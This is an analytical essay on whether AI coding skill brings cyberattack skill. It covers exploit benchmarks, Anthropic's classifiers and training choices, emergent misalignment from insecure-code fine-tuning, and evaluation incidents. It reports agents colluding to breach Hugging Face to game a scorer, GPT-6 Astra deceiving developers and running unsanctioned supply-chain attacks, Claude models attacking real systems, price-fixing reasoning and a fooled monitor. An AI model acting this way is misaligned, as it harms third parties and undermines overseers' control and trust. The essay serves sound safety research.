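In the LocalAI case, the agents would have needed to consider a user who types the address of a private file instead of a model's, and imagining a worst-case adversary is enough for that. They would also have needed the owner's rule that users may read the models folder and nothing else. An agent could guess part of that rule, since hardly any owner wants strangers reading the list of accounts. The exact boundary is harder to guess, and a guess that is too strict might break a feature that somebody relies on.

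In the syft case, the attacker only has to read a file that the user has published. The agents missed that the value is secret and that other people will see the output. This is evidence that they fail because they don't think about the owner, rather than because they lack a theory of attackers. The field was called a password, and the agents certainly know what passwords are for, so it is hard to believe that they lacked the knowledge. More likely, nothing in the task led them to connect the field's name with the place where the tool would print it, and a general request for security didn't either.

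The existing studies can't separate these possibilities for SSRF and information exposure. Wu and colleagues' reminder mentions neither the owner's rules nor an attacker, and Santos de Moura and colleagues used only prompts that didn't ask for security. Researchers could run an inexpensive experiment on the 15 scenarios at the bottom of the benchmark. They could give one group of agents the owner's rule ("the password is secret"), tell another group about an opponent ("some users will try to read files that aren't theirs"), and ask a third, before it writes any code, who will see the program's output. If the question about the output worked as well as the other two prompts, the agents already had the knowledge they needed. If only the owner's rule worked, thinking about attackers couldn't replace asking the owner.

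## Whether skill at defence brings skill at attack

According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added. A model that is extremely good at breaking into other people's software therefore still left most of its own working programs open to attack when nobody mentioned security. The dispute over confinement depends more on the reverse question of whether a model that gets better at writing and repairing code also gets better at attack.

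### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that access was limited because the model could, at a user's request, find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

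The company's previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws but hardly ever exploit them. Carlini and colleagues gave it and Mythos Preview a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data gets into a program) in open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 of none.

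Mythos Preview's developers write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to exploit software flaws. They think this skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If they are right, developers can't improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to attack software.

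Their search procedure makes this plausible. They put the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, and give it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1, for a file that only defines constants, to 5, for one that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is. Separate copies of the model then read the files, guess what might be wrong and run the program to check, much as a programmer does when debugging. Another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters. The procedure doesn't describe an attacker's motives, budget or habits, so the model needs to consider at most a worst-case adversary.

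Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic's researchers instead trained Mythos Preview on attacks through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Attacks suit it well because a computer can easily check whether one worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. AI companies also have test environments from their own safety checks. Training of this kind has produced sudden jumps in skill before, in competition mathematics and in programming. If these outsiders are right, a developer who left out the training on attacks would get a model that programs well but is much less skilled at attack.

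Outsiders can't inspect the training, so this suspicion rests on the pattern of scores. Anthropic's denial is first-hand but comes from an interested party, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out exercises that resemble attacks, such as tracking down the cause of a crash. The scores are ambiguous too, because a larger model that is better at nearly everything would probably be better at attack as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, notes that Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities over time, and attributes this to the model's size. Later models provide better evidence, because Anthropic says that it kept cyber tasks out of their training.

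### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Cyber skill has at least two parts, which both explanations treat as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit for a known weakness. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender repairing the software mainly needs the first.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Sceptics had said that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI explains that they could think so because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several older benchmarks were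 too easy for both models to show a difference.

Newer benchmarks show large differences between models in their ability to exploit flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The benchmark awards credit for each of 16 steps, from making the program reach the flaw to taking it over completely. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved complete takeover on 21 of the 41, and no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 within two hours each and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

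The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and an earlier model might also have found many flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

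One case can't settle this, since curl may have had few flaws left. But it fits Anthropic's statement in March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". So for a while, a model could find serious flaws in Firefox and still be nearly useless to someone who wanted to exploit them.

Exploiting vulnerabilities is harder than finding them, and models became good at it later, so nobody had to plan the separation between the two skills. It is unclear whether a developer can keep them apart in a stronger model.

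### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to subtract a skill

Anthropic publicly released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, soon after announcing Mythos Preview. In the release announcement, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them while leaving its other abilities alone. It didn't describe the method, and it claimed a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering.

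If the reduction worked, coding scores should have risen while cyber scores stayed flat, which is roughly what happened. According to thezvi's summary of the system card for Opus 4.7, the safety report Anthropic publishes with each model, the model solved 96 per cent of the hacking exercises in Cybench, the same as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 triggered 73 per cent of the known memory errors in CyberGym, against 74 for Opus 4.6 and 83 for Mythos Preview. The news site gentic.news calls the flat CyberGym score a policy choice.

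Other scores fit that reading less well. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced full exploits in 1.2 per cent of attempts, hardly more than the 0.8 per cent of Opus 4.6, but it partly succeeded in 45 per cent, up from 23 per cent for Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and Opus 4.7 was the only model apart from Mythos Preview to break one particular contract. Cybench could not have shown much gain, since Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly everything in it.

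The flat scores might also have nothing to do with the reduction. Measuring how much skill the method removed would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction. Anthropic may have made such a comparison, but the public scores allow comparison only with the model's predecessor and a much stronger model.

### Opus 5 and training without cyber tasks

Anthropic used a simpler method for its next models and left cyber tasks out of their training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, reports that the model was still somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most cyber tests when both ran without safeguards. Claude Opus 5 followed in July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* repeats that Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, and adds that it improved substantially at them anyway because it had become more capable in general.

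Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has enough figures to compare skill at coding, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. The last column shows Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's. The coding score in the Mythos 5 column is from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: real software problems solved (SWE-bench Pro) | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% | 99% |
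| Finding: open-source targets with a flaw found (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Exploiting: complete takeovers on the same targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Exploiting: full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| Exploiting: complete V8 exploits in 410 attempts (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Multi-stage simulated attacks completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

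The last column gives some evidence that the skills can be separated. Opus 5 equals the stronger related model at coding and at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them, which is the pattern a developer would want in a tool for defenders. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of that gap to Opus 5's lack of cyber training.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests the opposite. Anthropic says it trained neither model on cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and 99 complete V8 exploits, compared with 2. In May 2026, complete V8 exploits had set Mythos Preview apart from every other model Cheng and colleagues tested. Two months later, Opus 5 could write them without cyber training. It also wrote 131 Firefox exploits, nearly three-quarters of the 181 that Mythos Preview wrote in April, when Anthropic considered that model too risky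 for general release.

This is the best evidence for Carlini and colleagues' account of how the skill arises, but it has weaknesses. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws by then, so the model may have read about some of them. Anthropic also trained it partly on data generated by other models, which could pass on the skill without any cyber task. CyScenarioBench avoids the first problem because its makers wrote the scenarios from scratch and keep them private. On this test, Opus 5 scored only about nine points higher than Opus 4.8, close to its ten-point gain on SWE-bench Pro. Still, a nine-point gain on a test of attack, without any training for it, is hard to reconcile with the idea that only targeted training brings the skill.

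It is also unclear why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, so the two are different models and may differ in size as well as training. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and it has an interest in showing that a model it sells to everyone isn't its best attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller gap. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated company networks, starting from a foothold inside each.

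- On a network with ordinary weaknesses, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as often as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- On a similar network with basic defences, no model has ever finished. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one further than any other model had, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
- On a simulated industrial plant, Opus 5 did better on average than Mythos 5 and worse than Mythos Preview, the only model to complete that attack.

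The institute judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once the models have access. It warns that the networks were small and had no active defenders.

The two sets of results probably differ because the tests demand different skills. Writing a complete browser exploit takes deep, specialised work on one program. The institute's networks contain outdated software, wrong settings and reused passwords, and getting through them takes patience, planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. Coding agents need the same qualities for long programming jobs, so developers can hardly remove them. Leaving out cyber training therefore seems to limit specialised exploit writing, if anything, rather than the ability to break into ordinary networks.

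Little of this requires a model of people. Browser exploits and crashes involve only software, and the AI models improved at them without anyone teaching them about criminals. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security, but the published scores don't show how much that matters. These results suggest that better coding widens an AI's range of skills, whatever it knows about people.

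### Repairing what you can't exploit

A defender might hope for a model that can repair flaws it couldn't exploit. There are good reasons to think this possible, since the two jobs differ so much. Repairing a flaw requires a programmer to understand its cause and remove it, whereas exploiting it requires an attacker to get past all the other protections in the program and the operating system.

Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps a cloud computing service's customers separate from one another, but failed to build a working exploit from it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that human reviewers and automated testing had missed. Carlini and colleagues think even an expert would find it hard to turn this flaw into an exploit. The maintainers can fix both flaws without waiting for proof that an exploit is possible.

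The same was true of Opus 4.6 on a larger scale. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that the model had found in Firefox. All of them were real, but the model could almost never write an exploit.

However, these cases mostly measure finding flaws, not repairing them. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence, and it scores rules for spotting intrusions in a computer's logs. None of the benchmarks requires a model to repair anything. General coding tests include plenty of repairs, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 fixed a bug in a popular package manager, including a case that the community's patch had missed. But a repair that passes functional tests may still leave the code open to attack, as when LangChain's address check did not account for redirects.

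A proper test would ask a model, in separate trials, to find, exploit and repair the same set of flaws. A repair should count only if the program still works, the known attack fails and a skilled tester can't get round the patch. If the model correctly repaired the flaws it couldn't exploit about as often as those it could, a developer would lose little by building a model that only repairs.

Defenders would still lose something, because skill at exploiting helps them decide what to repair first. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could check a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that used the model, found that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which showed them which minor bugs to fix. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its danger rating in 89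 per cent of them. As Aitel and Geer argued, this help with ranking matters most in systems with thousands of flaws.

A defender usually needs only a crash to confirm that a flaw exists. Cheng and colleagues say that a proof of concept shows that an attacker can reach a bug, but not that the attacker could do harm with it. All the models they tested could produce a proof of concept. A model that can't write full exploits could therefore still find flaws, confirm them and test whether a patch stops the crash, but it would be worse at ranking the flaws by severity.

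This applies mainly to memory errors, because tools can detect them automatically. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them partly for that reason. A missing access check doesn't cause a crash, and a model can recognise one only if it knows the owner's rules about who should have access.

Repairing the flaws also depended more on people than on the models. By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than one per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic had professional reviewers check each serious report before sending it on, to avoid flooding the maintainers.

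### Limiting requests instead of skill

Since Anthropic couldn't keep the skill out of its models, it limits what people can use them for. The clearest example is Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic says have the same capabilities and differ in the safeguards around Fable 5.

The safeguards on Opus 5 work in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation. When it flags one, a second AI model reviews the conversation, and the decision to block depends on both verdicts. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

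According to thezvi's account of Opus 4.7, Anthropic sorts requests into three kinds. The system blocks requests that have almost no innocent use. It also blocks those that have innocent uses but could do great harm, unless Anthropic has approved the user. It allows those with frequent innocent uses and limited risk.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption. Approved applicants can use the model, which has the same skill for all users, to verify vulnerabilities or hunt for bugs that companies pay rewards for. Businesses can also get permission to test networks by attacking them.

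Anyone may ask Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic explains that people who search compiled programs are more likely to be attackers without access to the source. The rule therefore relies on a behavioural model of attackers, which predicts who is asking from what they ask for.

For commercial software, whose source code is normally private, it is reasonable to guess that someone who has the code is a defender. The guess is much less reliable for open-source software such as Linux, Firefox's engine and V8, because attackers can read the code as easily as defenders. For these programs, protection depends on the other half of the rule, which still blocks requests to write exploits. Anthropic has in effect drawn its line between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, and exploitation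 is also where Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5.

Blocking by request also hinders honest users. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult science and engineering tasks, the model's safety classifiers flagged 42 per cent of the agent's requests, affecting 26 per cent of attempts. Some of these flags were probably false alarms about biology, which the classifiers also cover. For Opus 5, 5 per cent of requests were flagged, affecting 4 per cent of attempts. Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, mainly because looking for flaws in source code is an ordinary part of programming.

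The safeguards on Opus 5 have held up fairly well in tests. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on the other tasks. A second firm found nothing in 16 hours, and a third ran an automated attacker 150 times on each task without success. An earlier article in the trade publication ITPro was more doubtful about the same approach in Opus 4.7, arguing that a refusal never guarantees that a determined person can't reach the skill behind it. A hundred hours is very little compared with what a government or a criminal group could spend.

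With these safeguards on, Opus 4.8 performed about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.7, although it was stronger without them. Leaving cyber tasks out of the training had not prevented this gain, but the classifiers offset it. They restrict the model's actions, while its skill keeps growing with every improvement in coding.

That kind of confinement lasts only as long as the developer controls the computers running the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without a classifier. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. They didn't say how many would come with safeguards.

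## Whether security training and security work spill into other behaviour

Classifiers like the ones on Opus 5 restrict a model from outside, so they don't show how it would behave without them. Some people worry that training a model on security flaws and attacks might change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, or that a model working on a security task might go beyond the scope of the task.

### Training a model to write insecure code

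In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several language models only on examples in which the assistant's answer contained code with a security hole. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because narrow training produced a broad change.

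For the thumbnail service, an example of this kind would be a request for code that fetches a picture from a link. The answer is working code that also lets strangers read internal pages, with no warning about the flaw.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples for comparison.

| What the training examples contained | Broad misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no educational purpose given | Yes |
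| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, presented as educational | No |

The secure-code set rules out the explanation that any narrow training on code wears away a model's earlier safety training. The educational set is more informative because only the purpose of the code differs. A thumbnail service with a server-side request forgery vulnerability fails a user who wanted a working service, but helps a teacher who wanted to show a class what the vulnerability looks like. The code could be identical in both cases, and it would be equally dangerous if anyone installed it.

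So the models seem to have picked up something about the intention behind the code. Perhaps, in the human writing that models learn from, people who secretly sabotage a client's software tend to be unpleasant in other ways, and training a model to write sabotaged code strengthens that whole character.

A less psychological explanation also fits. Models will often write a vulnerable example for a class already, so training on the educational set had little to change. Training a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code has to push it away from what it had learned about helping people, and this may weaken other habits too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* fits this explanation, since its subtitle describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment. Researchers could test the two explanations by training one model on vulnerabilities that look like honest mistakes and another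 on vulnerabilities that look deliberate, with both sets equally far from good code. If the programmer's apparent character matters, the honest mistakes should do less damage.

On either explanation, the trouble comes from a mismatch between the request and the answer, not from anything specific to vulnerable code. The effect also varies between models. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both of which are now old.

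The researchers taught models to write insecure code, whereas a developer who wants secure software teaches them to write secure code, so this result is not good evidence against security training in general. The secure-code set was the experiment's closest equivalent to a course in secure coding, and training on it did no broad harm. That is mildly reassuring, though training on a set of careful examples is much lighter than long reinforcement learning against attack tests.

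Training models to attack systems is harder to classify. When a company asks a model to break into its own practice target, the break-in resembles the teacher's example, because the person asking wants it. But reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour reaches the goal. If the rules forbid one route and the grader can't tell which route the model took, the training rewards rule-breaking as well as skill.

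### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in practice targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 joined an attack that breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

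OpenAI let three outsiders study the records, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked and hoped to find records of other runs at Hugging Face. The agents were less interested in stealing solutions, since many were already confident that their own tasks had none.

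An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited through the flaw that the task specifies, so an agent given one of those can only fail or cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the piece of secret data that counts as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any proof obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of them attacked a real company to get round this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built it, and the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

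The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the cheating research would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others.

Very little of this depends on understanding criminals. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted money or had anything against Hugging Face. They concentrated on predicting the scorer, and predicted it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant's mass transit example fits quite well here, because they were concerned with a system that seeks its judge's approval, although this judge was a program.

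A coding agent is also scored, usually by a set of tests, and may also be given a task it can't finish honestly. Although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, the wish to pass is not specific to security and could also arise in ordinary programming.

The security setting helped the agents find each other. Wijk and colleagues think that tasks about exploiting existing software lead agents to look for other versions of it and for advice online. Those searches drew the agents to the shared system where they met. Agents with a task like formatting dates would have had less reason to go there.

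The investigators had six days on the premises and more material than people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the other model, a research system that OpenAI calls highly persistent and never intended to release. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI staff told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, before this evaluation, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether training on attacks produced that behaviour.

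### An attack nobody asked for

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber capability. Later that month AISI published the results of a simulated security test in which it gave Astra a limited set of targets and put no real systems at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, and so reaches everyone who uses it.

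Unlike the Hugging Face agents, Astra targeted people, or at least simulated ones. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. This is much closer than a browser exploit to the manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, and an AI that knew software but had no model of people could hardly have done it.

Astra often asked permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took that as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It is hard to know how much credit to give Astra for asking, because asking suggests it understood that the action might matter, but it sometimes went ahead without a person's approval.

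AISI then tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on certain named local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, according to Help Net Security. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on the study, says the model defended its actions as harmless or not forbidden. It also says the testers had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes looked unpromising from the start.

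The 29.2 per cent figure counts completed attacks, which makes it a mixture of two things:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each try in 30 per cent of runs, and one succeeds in a fifth of its tries and the other in nearly all. The first would score 6 per cent and the second close to 30, although both were equally willing to break the rules. AISI also saw Astra engage in unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 6.3 and 29.2 per cent. But the gap is a poor measure of how much more willing Astra is.

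### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test that gives a model hard or impossible tasks and records whether it goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

OpenAI also compared the models on ordinary work, in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. It adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

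| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation: runs with a completed attack outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's hard or impossible tasks: cases in which the model went beyond its permitted targets | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's coding tasks: serious flags per 10,000 tasks | 13 | 6 |

OpenAI sells Astra and has an interest in the second and third rows, but the conflict can be explained without doubting the figures. The company designed its test around an incident it had just spent weeks studying, and it may well have improved the model's behaviour in that sort of situation. AISI's simulation offered a different temptation, which involved persuading strangers. A model can learn not to repeat a known mistake and still make a related one that nobody tested for. OpenAI warns in the system card that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model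 is reliable in other settings.

A model may also behave differently when it notices it is being tested. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. A model might attack freely because the victims aren't real, or hold back because somebody is watching, so the effect could raise or lower the rate.

### Safeguards off, attacks requested

All these security tests ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because the testers wanted to see what the models could do. The results therefore overstate what would happen in customer use. Anthropic assessed four incidents involving its own models and found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three it examined in depth.

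In those four incidents, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Its reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. But when Anthropic's researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the victims were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional target's.

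Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no aims beyond the assigned exercise, and it thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. This is plausible, because a model told to attack has already accepted breaking in as its task and only has to decide which system to target. In ordinary work, such as building an online shop, it would first have to come up with the idea of breaking in.

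The instructions in these evaluations were also often vague. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. In July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's prompts listed permitted and forbidden systems, but OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, and that AISI lists this as a possible cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

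Willison is right that the set-up invited trouble, but that doesn't fully explain what the agents did. In 112 of the 122 runs, under the same general conditions, the agents took no such action. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic's researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Its failure looks like the one behind the printed password in Syft, where the agents didn't stop to ask what the owner would want.

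Long, unsupervised work adds to the danger, because a model that tries hundreds of ideas in a row has many more chances to try a forbidden one than a model that answers one question. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, with no person approving the steps. Coding agents now work for long stretches too, so this risk extends beyond security work.

### Does more skill mean more straying?

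If attack skill made models more likely to exceed their permissions, more skilled models should do so more often. In Anthropic's follow-up tests, three models attempted a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

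Mythos 5.1 is much better at cyberattacks than Opus 5, which Anthropic didn't train on cyber tasks, but the two overstepped about equally often. The rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ far more. In this small sample, a model's willingness to overstep doesn't follow from its skill, and Opus 5's rate was well above zero even without cyber training. All three models are from one company, and the rates are rough. The newer two attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so nobody knows how they would act on the real internet.

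Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning. It didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it, and more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. It also appeared outside security work, in a business evaluation where Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A habit of finding reasons to finish a task is harmful in any setting, but more so in a model that can break into computer systems.

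It also weakens oversight. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated. Garrabrant had worried that overseers couldn't tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. In this case, the monitor misjudged thoughts about whether a place was real.

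### The missing comparison with ordinary coding

Testing whether security work itself makes agents overstep requires observing the same agents doing other work under the same conditions. OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks are the closest available comparison, but the conditions differ. Astra received about 6 serious flags per 10,000 of those tasks, whereas AISI's 29.2 per cent amounts to 2,920 completed attacks per 10,000 runs. The coding tasks came from employees who presumably wanted ordinary software, while the testers had asked for an attack. The two rates also count different things, a monitor's alarms in one case and completed attacks in the other.

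Anthropic looked for further incidents in about 481 million transcripts, many of them from evaluations and training unrelated to security. It found no other case as bad as the four, all of which came from cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. This is some evidence that such incidents are concentrated in security exercises. However, the search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, and agents without that access had no chance to misuse it.

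No laboratory or institute seems to have published a matched comparison of attack work and ordinary coding. Such a study would give one model two jobs of equal length, with the same access, no safeguards and no honest way to succeed. One job would be to exploit a program that can't be exploited, and the other to make the thumbnail service pass a test that needs a password the model doesn't have. Researchers would count how often the model looked for a way round the obstacle. If the rates were similar, the cause would be impossible tasks and persistence, and ordinary coding agents would have the same problem. If the rate were much higher on the first job, being asked to attack would itself make a model more likely to overstep. To separate the effect of the work from that of the training, researchers would need to repeat both jobs with a copy of the model that had never trained on attacks.
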